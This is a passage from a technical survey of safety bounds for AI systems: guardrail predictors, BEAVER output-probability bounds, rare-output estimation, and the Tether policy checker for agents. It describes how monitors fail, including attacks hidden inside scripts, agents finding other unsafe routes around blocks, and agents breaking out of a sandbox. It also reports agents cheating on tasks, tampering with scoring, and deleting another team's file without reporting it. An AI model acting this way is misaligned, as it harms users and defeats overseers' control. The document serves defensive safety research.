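The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is

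(1/100)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

The researchers offer this number only to give a sense of scale. It depends entirely on independence, which the theorem doesn't assume. If one predictor in 1,000 has a blind spot that makes it misjudge all such replies, the share is at least one in 1,000. The voting programs described earlier failed together for a similar reason.

An appendix to the paper replaces the assumption of independence with a geometric argument. It treats a predictor's errors on all questions as a direction in a space with one dimension per question. Suppose 10,000 of a million questions matter for a harmful plan. If all directions are equally likely, those questions account for 1% of the total squared error on average, and the chance that they account for 2% or more is below 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

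However, a neural network uses the same weights to answer many questions, so its errors may vary in far fewer independent ways. With 1,000 dimensions instead of a million, 10 of which matter, the same formula gives a bound of only 14%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful errors can stop being rare if they lie in directions that the network takes easily. A crucial empirical question is therefore how many independent ways a trained predictor can be wrong about danger.

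The argument for a small C_bad is consequence-invariance. If nothing in training refers to the effects of the answers, training does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident, for instance if networks that fit the data easily also tend to underestimate unfamiliar hazards. One proposed test is whether properties available to the training algorithm, such as the size of its corrections, predict which networks are dangerous. If they do, training might be selecting for danger indirectly.

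### What is proved, argued and assumed

Bengio and colleagues label their results carefully, using "theorem" and "proposition" for what they deduce and "claim", "argument" and "assumption" for the rest. The main premises and results have this support:

| Premise or result | Support |
|---|---|
| The risk is at most C_bad × R_shell, if C_bad really limits the enrichment | Proved |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
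| Rewarding real-world outcomes breaks consequence-invariance | Argued |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued, with a proof for the idealised geometry |
| Training does little to enrich them | Argued |
| With enough training, the predictor approaches the posterior | Assumed |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment | Assumed |
| Nobody has engineered the data or the prior to cause harm | Assumed |

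The design also has requirements that nobody has yet shown how to meet in full. The training objective must reach its minimum only at the posterior, and it must give enough weight to questions about harm, because a low average error can hide large errors on a few questions. If safety questions get 1% of the weight, an overall average error of 0.1% is compatible with an average error of 10% on those questions. LawZero's claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety therefore holds only if accuracy includes accuracy about rare dangers.

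Bengio and colleagues also offer a weaker result that doesn't need the limit on enrichment. If the predictor approaches the posterior, and a guardrail using the posterior is safe, then the real guardrail becomes safe in the limit of unlimited training. This result gives no probability for a predictor after a finite amount of training.

The argument concerns only hidden goals that arise in the predictor itself. It doesn't cover errors due to limited data or computing power, deliberate misuse, malicious inputs, or the behaviour of agents or groups of predictors built on top of the system. It also leaves out hazards that the data don't reveal, because it measures danger by the posterior rather than by actual outcomes. When refusing to answer is risky, as for a grid controller that must keep supplying power, the guardrail needs a separate analysis.

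The argument also doesn't cover harms that need only one mistake. If a single wrong answer can lead a DNA synthesiser to make a dangerous sequence, the harm doesn't require a long pattern of coordinated errors, so dangerous predictors need not be rare. The formula still applies, but R_shell could be large.

Tests could refute the premises more easily than confirm them. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would show that R_shell or C_bad is larger than hoped, but finding none would prove much less. By the 3/n rule, even 3,000 independent training runs without a dangerous predictor would support a bound of only one in 1,000, and that assumes the testers would recognise a dangerous predictor. Measuring R_shell directly would also be hard, because an untrained network almost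 never has a loss as low as a trained one, so random draws would hardly ever land in the groups that matter most.

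## Bounds on the probability that a language model gives a forbidden output

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A tester who can read them can therefore calculate exactly how likely a response is, even if the model has never produced it. For the drone and the taxiing aircraft, engineers could only estimate such probabilities from test data.

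To calculate the exact probability that a model gives a forbidden response to a prompt, a tester would have to check every possible response and add up the probabilities of the forbidden ones. Language models' vocabularies contain around 150,000 tokens, so there are 22 billion possible responses of just two tokens. Most of them are extremely improbable. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a tool of the same name that checks the most probable responses and keeps track of the rest. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues released it in December 2025, and the figures here come from a later revision.

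### Searching the most probable responses first

BEAVER needs a prompt, access to the model's token probabilities and a checker, which is a program that labels any finished response as allowed or forbidden. At the start, the whole probability of 1 is unexplored. The tool then repeats these steps:

1. Pick the unexplored piece of text with the highest probability.
2. If the text is unfinished, run the model once and divide the text's probability among all possible next tokens.
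3. If the text is finished, run the checker and move its probability to the safe or the violating total.
4. Stop when no unexplored piece has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when the computing budget runs out.

In a toy example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a user asks for a command that lists files, and the checker forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. After eight runs of the model, the safe total is 0.58, the violating total is 0.09, and 0.33 is unexplored. The unexplored responses might all be safe or all forbidden, so

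violating total ≤ P(violation) ≤ violating total + unexplored remainder.

The violation probability is therefore between 0.09 and 0.42. If a longer search on another prompt found safe outputs with a total probability of 0.90 and violating outputs with a total of 0.02, leaving 0.08 unexplored, the range would be 0.02 to 0.10. These bounds have no confidence level, because the tool draws no random sample.

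A longer text is never more probable than its beginning, so starting with the most probable pieces reaches a given tolerance in the fewest runs. At any length, fewer than 1,000 texts can each have a probability above 0.001, so a search with that tolerance and a limit of 32 tokens needs fewer than 32,000 runs. The remainder can still be large, since 10,000 pieces with a probability of 0.00005 each have a total probability of 0.5.

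### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three requirements:

- **Privacy:** the response, of up to 16 tokens, contains none of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus.
- **Secure code:** a C or C++ completion of up to 32 tokens matches none of a detector's patterns for insecure code.
- **Toxicity:** a classifier gives no part of the response, from its first token up to any later one, a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. The limit is again 32 tokens.

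The BEAVER experiments used 300 prompts for each requirement, most of which combined an ordinary test request with instructions that pressed the model to misbehave. A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that the violation probability is above 10%, safe if it proves that it is at most 10%, and open otherwise. The baseline draws random responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones.

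| Model and requirement | BEAVER: risky / safe / open | Baseline: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, secure code | 117 / 59 / 124 | 95 / 31 / 174 |
| Gemma-3-12B, toxicity | 281 / 1 / 18 | 52 / 0 / 248 |
| Qwen3-30B, secure code | 97 / 57 / 146 | 95 / 29 / 176 |
| Qwen3-30B, toxicity | 93 / 74 / 133 | 4 / 64 / 232 |

Across the five models, BEAVER certified toxicity risk for 7.6 times as many prompts as the baseline did, with less than a quarter of the model runs. For code, it certified risk for 1.2 times as many prompts with two-thirds of the runs. For privacy, the two methods' results were nearly the same, but the baseline needed 13 times as many runs.

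The comparison favors BEAVER because the baseline also has to reach certainty. An ordinary statistical test on random responses would settle many of these prompts quickly. If the true rate of toxic responses were 10%, the chance of seeing at least seven in ten random responses would be less than one in 100,000. Generating ten responses of 32 tokens takes at most 320 runs of the model, while BEAVER averaged 595 per toxicity prompt on Gemma.

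BEAVER's bounds are tight for short, predictable answers. For Qwen3-4B, the average probability of leaking an address was between 48.3% and 48.7%. The bounds on the average probability of a toxic response were wider, at 9% and 32%, because the model can continue a sentence in many ways. More computation narrows the bounds slowly. On code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of runs from 219 to 6,126 and narrowed the average gap between the bounds from 39 to 15 percentage points.

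To save memory, BEAVER also drops very unlikely tokens and counts their probability as unexplored. These tokens made up 2.4% of the probability on code and 1.8% on toxicity, so the average upper bounds could not have been lower than those figures with these settings. The experiments show that the tool can find high-risk prompts, but not that it can certify a very low risk. It might be able to do so where a model nearly always gives the same few short answers.

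In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search directly for harmful responses. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless responses and use the difference to guide the search. Even if the guidance is unreliable, the exact probabilities of the harmful responses found add up to a valid lower bound on the risk. Because it is only a lower bound, it can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

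Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of this method on 50 prompts per task. On the code task, it certified 12 prompts as risky for one model and 13 for another, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. The threshold was again 10%. Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer harms, so the comparison doesn't test the search's main purpose.

### From one prompt to many

A proof about one prompt says nothing about the next. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from those that users send, and the upper bounds on the violation probability average 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality, which gRoMA applied to pictures, gives the margin for prompts outside the sample. At 95% confidence it is

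√(ln 20 / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.039,

so the probability that a random prompt leads to a violation is at most about 0.049. Four-fifths of this bound comes from sampling the prompts. Even if the search proved every sampled prompt perfectly safe, the bound would fall only to 0.039. Reducing the margin to 0.001 would take 1.5 million prompts.

The margin is wide partly because, in this form of the inequality, it doesn't depend on how close the average is to zero. A sharper form gives a total of about 0.020. But the developer could get about as good a bound without BEAVER, by drawing one response to each prompt and counting the violations. The Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.017 if there are ten violations and 0.003 if there are none.

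Computing each prompt's exact probability of a violation adds little to a bound on the average risk, because a few prompts might always lead to a violation and the rest never. In that case, one response provides as much information about a prompt as its exact probability does. To bound the average risk, developers should therefore test more prompts, and use the exact search only to find which prompts are dangerous.

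Wadhwa and colleagues count the prompts that BEAVER certifies as risky and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for their share. With 95% confidence, for every model, at least 42% of the privacy prompts had a more than 10% chance of making it leak an address. For toxicity, the lower bound on the share of risky prompts ranged from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma.

These are lower bounds on how many prompts are risky, because open prompts count as not risky. A safety claim has to start from the number of prompts certified as safe, which was 142 out of 300 for Qwen3-4B and toxicity. This implies that at most about 58% of prompts carry a risk above 10%. The prompts come from only 50 base requests in many settings, so the result doesn't extend to new requests or to ordinary users.

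### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Other researchers give up certainty to estimate much smaller probabilities. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) draw prompts at random and have the model always choose its most probable token. They estimate how often a random prompt makes the model choose a particular token, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their models are tiny, with one, two or four layers.

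One of Wu and Hilton's methods is importance sampling. Suppose that one prompt in a million triggers the forbidden token. Testers draw prompts from an altered distribution in which each triggering prompt is 100,000 times as likely, and count each hit as 1/100,000 of a hit. A hundred hits in 1,000 prompts then give an estimate of one in a million. Another method records the network's internal values on ordinary prompts, splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts. A thousand prompts yield a million combinations, but the method assumes the parts are independent. Wu and Hilton found that both methods outperformed random sampling, with importance sampling performing best.

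Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of zero, while recombination tends to overestimate the probability. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which a developer could not do in practice.

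Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into more common stages. For example, if a tenth of the cases that reach each of six stages pass it, the final probability is one in a million. The method was usually more accurate when errors in either direction counted equally, but recombination could still do better when underestimates were penalized much more, as in a safety assessment.

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton worked, wants to avoid sampling altogether. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that passes an approximate probability distribution through a network without running the network on any input. The algorithm beat sampling on simple networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, especially for rare events, but those networks had random weights. In *AlgZoo*, the center says that matching sampling on a particular trained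 model with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough".

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to the responses of full-sized models. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then weight each response to correct for how much more likely the change made it. Their estimates matched those from random sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

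Testing only one response per query can understate the risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it always chose the most probable token. When it generated 10,000 random responses to each query, 74% of the queries got at least one harmful response. Small changes in wording can also raise the risk. The estimated risk for one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in 8 million, but 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings, none of which was meant as an attack.

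### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how risky the worst query will be once a model has many users. They measure the probability p of a harmful response to each test query, then use the ten riskiest queries to fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of queries. If the line fits, every tenfold increase in queries divides −ln p by the same factor.

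As an invented example, suppose this factor is 2 and the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a probability of e⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000, of producing a harmful response. The riskiest of 10,000 should then have a probability of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, and the riskiest of 100,000 should have a probability of e⁻², or 14%. A developer who sees no harmful response in a small test can therefore still expect a dangerous query after release.

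Jones and colleagues tested this method on Claude models, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a forbidden output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. In most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because sampling whole responses took a lot of computation.

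The forecast is not a risk bound because, like RoMA, it extrapolates from an assumed shape of the tail, although it fits that shape only to the extreme values. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues have since replaced the fixed sentence with their estimates of overall harm. They accurately predicted the worst risk among unseen queries, but they had split a set of rewordings at random, so many of the unseen queries probably closely resembled queries in the test set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the forecasts to AI agents and trains the agents so that their worst cases are easier to forecast.

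### Compact proofs

A proof that covers every prompt would avoid sampling error. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for 151 very small models. Each model reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could also run every case, and they found an average accuracy of 99.92%.

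To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out what the models had learned. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower number, then copies the number with the most weight. A proof can use this explanation to check groups of similar inputs together, but it must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Computer operations | Proven accuracy |
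|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the model's basic structure | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about 4 million times less computation, but its bound on the error rate is 4.7%, almost 60 times the true rate. The gap would probably be wider for larger models, because the unexplained parts add up. If ten parts can each shift a result by 1 unit, a proof has to allow for a total shift of 10, although independent shifts would typically add up to about 3.

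In 2026 researchers were still working on small models or small parts of larger ones. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main bottleneck is writing the proofs by hand, and proposes deriving them automatically from a tool that extracts features from a network. AI systems can now write many proofs, but they would still have to deal with the parts of the network that remain unexplained. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) works at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. It replaces some of the network's components with ordinary programs and verifies, on 1,280 prompts, a circuit that closes quotation marks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof techniques remain hard to scale to modern language models.

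### Harms the checker misses

BEAVER's bound covers only what the checker flags. The code detector looks for known patterns, so it misses new kinds of security holes. As with a gap in a specification, the true risk is at least the rate of harms the checker misses, however low BEAVER's bound is. Someone has to estimate the checker's error rate separately, probably by reviewing a sample of responses, and the 3/n rule then limits how low a risk the whole argument can establish.

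False alarms also matter when forbidden outputs are rare. Angell and colleagues use a language model as the judge and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, it will probably raise at least one false alarm on a query with 10,000 harmless responses. Llama-3.1-8B appeared to fail on 74% of queries, but some of those apparent failures may therefore be errors by the judge.

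### Long responses and conversations

Suppose the most probable token always has a probability of 0.9. BEAVER can then easily find the most probable response of 32 tokens, which has a probability of 0.034. After 66 tokens, the probability of even the most probable text falls below the tolerance of 0.001. If every response is longer than that, the search stops before it completes any of them, and the violation probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

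Refusals are hard to certify as safe because a model can phrase them in so many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to test models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In 301 cases, a model decided in its reasoning to refuse a request for toxic text, but BEAVER could certify the answer as safe in only one of them.

In a conversation, the next prompt also depends on what the user does with the last response, and the model's probabilities don't cover that. Angell and colleagues suggest adding a simulated user, but the result would depend on how closely the simulation matches real users, just as the taxiing result depended on the model of the aircraft.

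### Users who search for bad prompts

An upper bound for one prompt also limits the risk from repeating that prompt, by the union bound. But a user can also change the prompt, and the 28% risk after rewording shows how much that can raise the risk. An average over ordinary prompts doesn't protect against an attacker, because an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. Jones and colleagues also leave out attackers who adapt their queries to the model's responses.

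Wadhwa and colleagues argue that proofs matter most for models with published weights, because users can remove any external guardrail. But those users can also retrain the model or alter its internal activity, as Angell and colleagues do to make harmful responses more common. A BEAVER certificate applies only to the original weights and the settings used in the proof.

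## AI agents whose actions are checked against a proved policy

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. The model proposes a tool call, such as opening a file, sending a message or making a payment, and ordinary software carries it out. Developers can put a checker between the two that compares each proposed call with a formal policy and blocks any that break it. The shields described earlier work in much the same way, but their rules concern physical movements instead of files and network addresses.

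The proof needs to cover only the checker and its policy, which are small programs with exact rules. It must hold for any action the model proposes, even if an attacker controls the model.

### Following a secret through copies

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, present a checker from Google DeepMind for agents that type commands into a Linux computer. In their example, an agent may read a company's confidential inventory and may upload status reports to an outside website, but it must not upload the inventory. The agent proposes three commands:

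1. Upload the file report.txt.
2. Copy the inventory into report.txt.
3. Upload the file report.txt.

Commands 1 and 3 are identical, so a checker that looks at one command at a time can't allow one and block the other. Tether can treat them differently because it labels every file as public, internal, sensitive or secret. A copy takes the label of its source, so the report is sensitive after command 2, and Tether blocks command 3.

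The number of temporary files the agent uses along the way makes no difference. Some other checkers search a log of past events for forbidden patterns. They need a separate rule for each chain length, so they miss any chain longer than their rules cover.

The agent also has a label. When it reads a file, its label rises to at least the file's label, because anything it later writes or sends may contain what it read.

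The text of a command often doesn't show what the command will do. A Python script, for example, can open any file. Tether therefore runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It translates the record into abstract actions of 11 kinds, such as read, copy and upload. If the policy allows these actions, Tether releases the traffic and makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards both.

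### A proof for sequences of any length

The policy that Sistla and colleagues tested has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. They proved that it maintains seven invariants, which are statements that stay true however long the agent runs. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context, the text that the model can see.

The proof is by induction, which means showing that the statement is true at the start and that no single step can make it false. In simplified form:

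- At the start, the agent's label is no higher than sensitive.
- Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise the agent's label. The policy blocks both if the source has the label secret.
- An action that Tether blocks changes no labels.

So if the agent's label is no higher than sensitive before a step, it is still no higher than sensitive afterwards. This holds for every step, so the proof covers runs of any length. The proof also has to show that labels carry over when data is copied or combined. A copy of a secret file is labeled secret, and so is any file that combines it with others, so the agent can't read those either.

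Another invariant is that an agent can't gain administrator rights after it has read sensitive, secret or untrusted data. Sistla and colleagues had a language model write the proofs, which the Lean proof checker verified, as in the drone study.

### What has to hold outside the proof

The theorem is about labels and abstract actions, so it applies to a real computer only if every real action passes through Tether. This requires that the operating system, the software that records the requests and the network filter all work, and that the agent can't escape the sandbox. The last condition can fail, as it did when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

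Tether must also translate the requests correctly. If it misses a copy, the new file has a label that is too low, and the agent can upload it without breaking any rule. Linux offers many ways to copy data, so Sistla and colleagues tested the translation on random chains of file operations. They carried out each step by a randomly chosen method and compared Tether's labels with the known correct ones.

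Tether was also tested against an AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, that was told to steal confidential files or change protected ones. Against an early version, 40% of the model's attacks succeeded, partly because the translation overlooked hard links, which give one file several names. After repairs, none did. The test consisted of ten tasks with up to 15 rounds each. Even 150 independent rounds without a successful attack would support an upper bound of only one in 50 on the chance of success per round, and a more capable attacker might do better.

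Finally, the labels have to be right when the agent starts. In the tested policy, a file that no labelling rule matches counts as public. If no rule matches a file of passwords, the agent could upload it without violating any of the seven invariants.

### Results on recorded attacks

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which agents do software work. In some of the runs, the agent also pursues a harmful side task. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model judges each command.

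| Checker | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Giving the language model the exact policy reduced its false alarms but did not make it reliable. It sometimes allowed connections to addresses not on the approved list, and it missed attacks hidden inside scripts.

By the 3/n rule, 344 attacks without a miss would put Tether's miss rate below 0.9% with 95% confidence. That figure is too optimistic, because Sistla and colleagues had refined the policy by trying earlier versions on benchmark runs. The 344 also include only attacks in which Tether could trace every action. Tether can't yet follow data through databases or background programs. A stricter policy can ban both, but the researchers give no false-alarm rate for it.

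Other attacks break no rule about files or networks. For example, an agent editing a program can add a security hole that no one would notice without understanding the code. Sistla and colleagues classify 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other as beyond what any formal monitor can check, because detecting an attack in those runs requires judging content.

Most of the false alarms came from agents that edited protected files without being asked to, which an operator might want to know about anyway. Others came from commands that search the whole disk and so open secret files. Even if the agent never uses the contents of those files, Tether has to assume that it does. If one run in 10,000 were an attack (an invented figure), an operator would see about 470 false alarms for every real one.

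Blocking an agent's unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that it completes its tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of rules for agents and ways to enforce them. In one study, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and note that the evidence for it comes from a single study.

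### From a rule in English to a formal policy

Someone has to translate what an organisation wants into formal rules. Language models can write rules with correct syntax, but they often change the meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. They rate the evidence for most of their main findings as very weak, and newer models may do much better.

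Translating an ordinary rule takes judgment as well as skill, because the rule leaves questions open. For the rule "don't send customer data outside the company", the translator has to decide whether a contractor is outside the company and whether last month's total sales count as customer data. Under Tether's method, if a script reads the customer file and writes only the total to a new file, the new file gets the customer file's label, so the agent can't send the total to anyone who isn't allowed to see the customer data. Sistla and colleagues say they could easily add an action that lowers a label, but somebody would then have to decide when to allow it.

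Sistla and colleagues wrote their own policy iteratively. A language model proposed rules, the researchers tested them on benchmark runs and checked the invariants in Lean, and the model then revised the rules. The invariants make review easier, because a manager can read seven sentences more reliably than 24 rules full of exceptions. Even so, the researchers mention that security experts needed about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a system that controls what programs may do on Linux.

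### When the labels are guesses

In many organisations nobody has labelled every document, so a classifier has to estimate how likely each one is to be confidential. A simple checker might treat a document as confidential if that probability is above 50%. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) show that this can miss the combined risk of several messages. Suppose one message has a 45% chance of containing confidential material and another has a 25% chance. Both fall below the threshold, but the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%.

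Their monitor keeps the probabilities instead. Before each action, it computes an upper bound on the probability that the run will have violated the policy, and it blocks the action if the bound is above a set limit. The bound has to allow for errors that may be related in ways nobody has measured.

If two checks each miss 5% of violations and their errors are independent, both miss the same violation in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If they fail on exactly the same documents, such as scanned pages, both miss 5%. The individual miss rates are consistent with either case, so a guaranteed bound has to use 5%, which is 20 times the rate for independent errors. Running the same redaction tool twice is an extreme example, because the tool will probably miss the same names both times.

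In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent redacts file A, adds the contents of file B and sends the result to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction has a 10% chance of failing.

- Sensitive data from A gets through only if A is sensitive and the redaction fails. The probability of both is at most the smaller of the two, which is 10%.
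- The result is sensitive if data gets through from A or if B is sensitive. The probability of this is at most 10% + 20% = 30%, which it reaches if the two never happen together.

Assuming independence gives 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2%. If the company blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, the worst-case monitor blocks the message and the monitor that assumes independence allows it.

For a longer run, the monitor would have to assign a probability to every combination of true and false facts, choosing the probabilities that make a violation most likely while still matching the known rates. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, but 40 facts have about a trillion combinations.

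Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. They require these probabilities to meet conditions that hold in every valid distribution. Some sets of probabilities meet the conditions but don't come from any valid distribution, so the search covers every valid case and some impossible ones. The resulting bound may be too high but never too low. If engineers know that certain errors are independent or tend to occur together, adding this information may tighten the bound.

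The researchers tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 recorded agent runs, all short enough to compute the exact worst case. The correct decision was to block a run if its exact worst case exceeded the limit, which they set at 20%, 50% or 80%. Their monitor blocked every such run, as the theorem guarantees, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct. A simulation that assumed independence missed 30% to 40% of the command sequences it should have blocked. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, while an earlier worst-case tool took 1 second on the commands and 7 on the agent runs. (On six problems about leaks in cryptographic software, the earlier tool was faster.)

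These results show that the calculation is accurate and fast. They provide little evidence about how often real agents leak data, because the researchers generated the classifier probabilities and redaction failure rates at random.

On long runs the bound can become useless. If an agent combines 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that at least one is sensitive is 100%, and the monitor blocks the upload. If the files' chances were independent, the risk would be about 64%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can reach 100% even when every individual probability is small.

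Attackers are a more serious problem. The error rates come from tests on sample documents, with Clopper-Pearson bounds, and the method assumes that an attacker can't change those rates. But someone who can send the agent a document can word it to fool the classifier, making errors more frequent than they were in the tests. The worst case covers every way in which errors might coincide, but not an increase in their frequency.

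### Whether a perfect guard can exist

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output of a language model and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can tell, for every possible text, whether the policy forbids it. The proof assumes that the model can produce any finite text.

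An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as a perfect guard. Conversely, a perfect guard gives us an algorithm for deciding the policy. To find out whether a text is forbidden, we run the model on one prompt and random seed after another until it produces the text, then check whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce any text.

Some policies that are easy to state are undecidable. Suppose a policy forbids programs that delete a customer database, and a program performs some calculation and then deletes the database. The program violates the policy only if the calculation finishes. A perfect guard would therefore have to determine which calculations finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this in general. Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many outputs, because if it were wrong about only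 finitely many, a list of corrections would make it perfect.

The theorem rules out less than it may seem to:

- A guard can still block everything forbidden if it also blocks some permitted outputs.
- Its average error rate can still be tiny, because the theorem counts outputs without considering how often they occur.
- If the length of the output is limited, there are only finitely many outputs, and a perfect guard exists in principle. It may be impractical to build.
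- A monitor that sees every action of a running program can stop it just before it deletes the database. It doesn't have to predict whether the program will ever get that far.

The last point favours checkers like Tether, which judge actions as they happen. But the same limit applies when the harm lies in the content of a file, such as code that another computer will run later, and these are the attacks Tether can't detect. Undecidability also explains some of its false alarms. No algorithm can always tell whether the data a program writes depends on the data it has read, so Tether assumes that it does.

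Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about the meaning or effect of outputs specify a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated attacker. This would replace a guarantee that cannot be met with a risk bound that testers can check.

### How often agents break rules

The more often agents attempt forbidden actions, the more useful a checker is. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not file a report.

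The table shows some of the rates and what they would mean if runs were independent. At 0.8% per run, for example, the chance of at least one violation in 100 runs is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. The Claude figure comes from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one in 10 runs | At least one in 100 runs |
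|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The rates are averages over the 25 scenarios, so an agent with a rate of 0.8% might cheat in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would almost certainly see cheating within 100 runs, while other companies might see none. Gray Swan's scenarios also don't represent the mix of tasks that any particular company gives its agents.

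To estimate the risk with a checker in place, an analyst multiplies the rate of attempted violations by the share of attempts that the checker misses. Suppose an agent attempts a violation in 0.8% of runs, and a proved policy stops three-quarters of the attempts but doesn't cover the rest. The risk falls to 0.2% per run, or about 18% over 100 runs. As with the drone, the remaining risk comes from what the proof doesn't cover. The share of missed attempts may grow once the checker is running, because an agent that finds one route blocked may try another, as happened in the study of the verifier tax. Operators therefore need to measure that share with the checker running.

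## The assumptions the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases. The gatekeeper's result comes from invented numbers, the reactor's comes from a worked example, and the other figures come from published calculations and experiments.

| Case | Proved | Estimated | Assumed | Result | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking system and drone | Control logic | Failures in conditions the proofs don't cover | Sensors meet their guarantees elsewhere | Risk per run at most 5.41% (car) or 0.19% (drone) | Simulation |
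| Collision avoidance networks | Advisories for every input in a region | How often small disturbances cause errors | Sensors and aircraft behave as modelled | No bound on collisions | The networks alone |
| Taxiing aircraft | Risk that follows from given error rates | Camera error rates | One mistake doesn't make the next likelier | 0.9% within three moves (an estimate) | Model |
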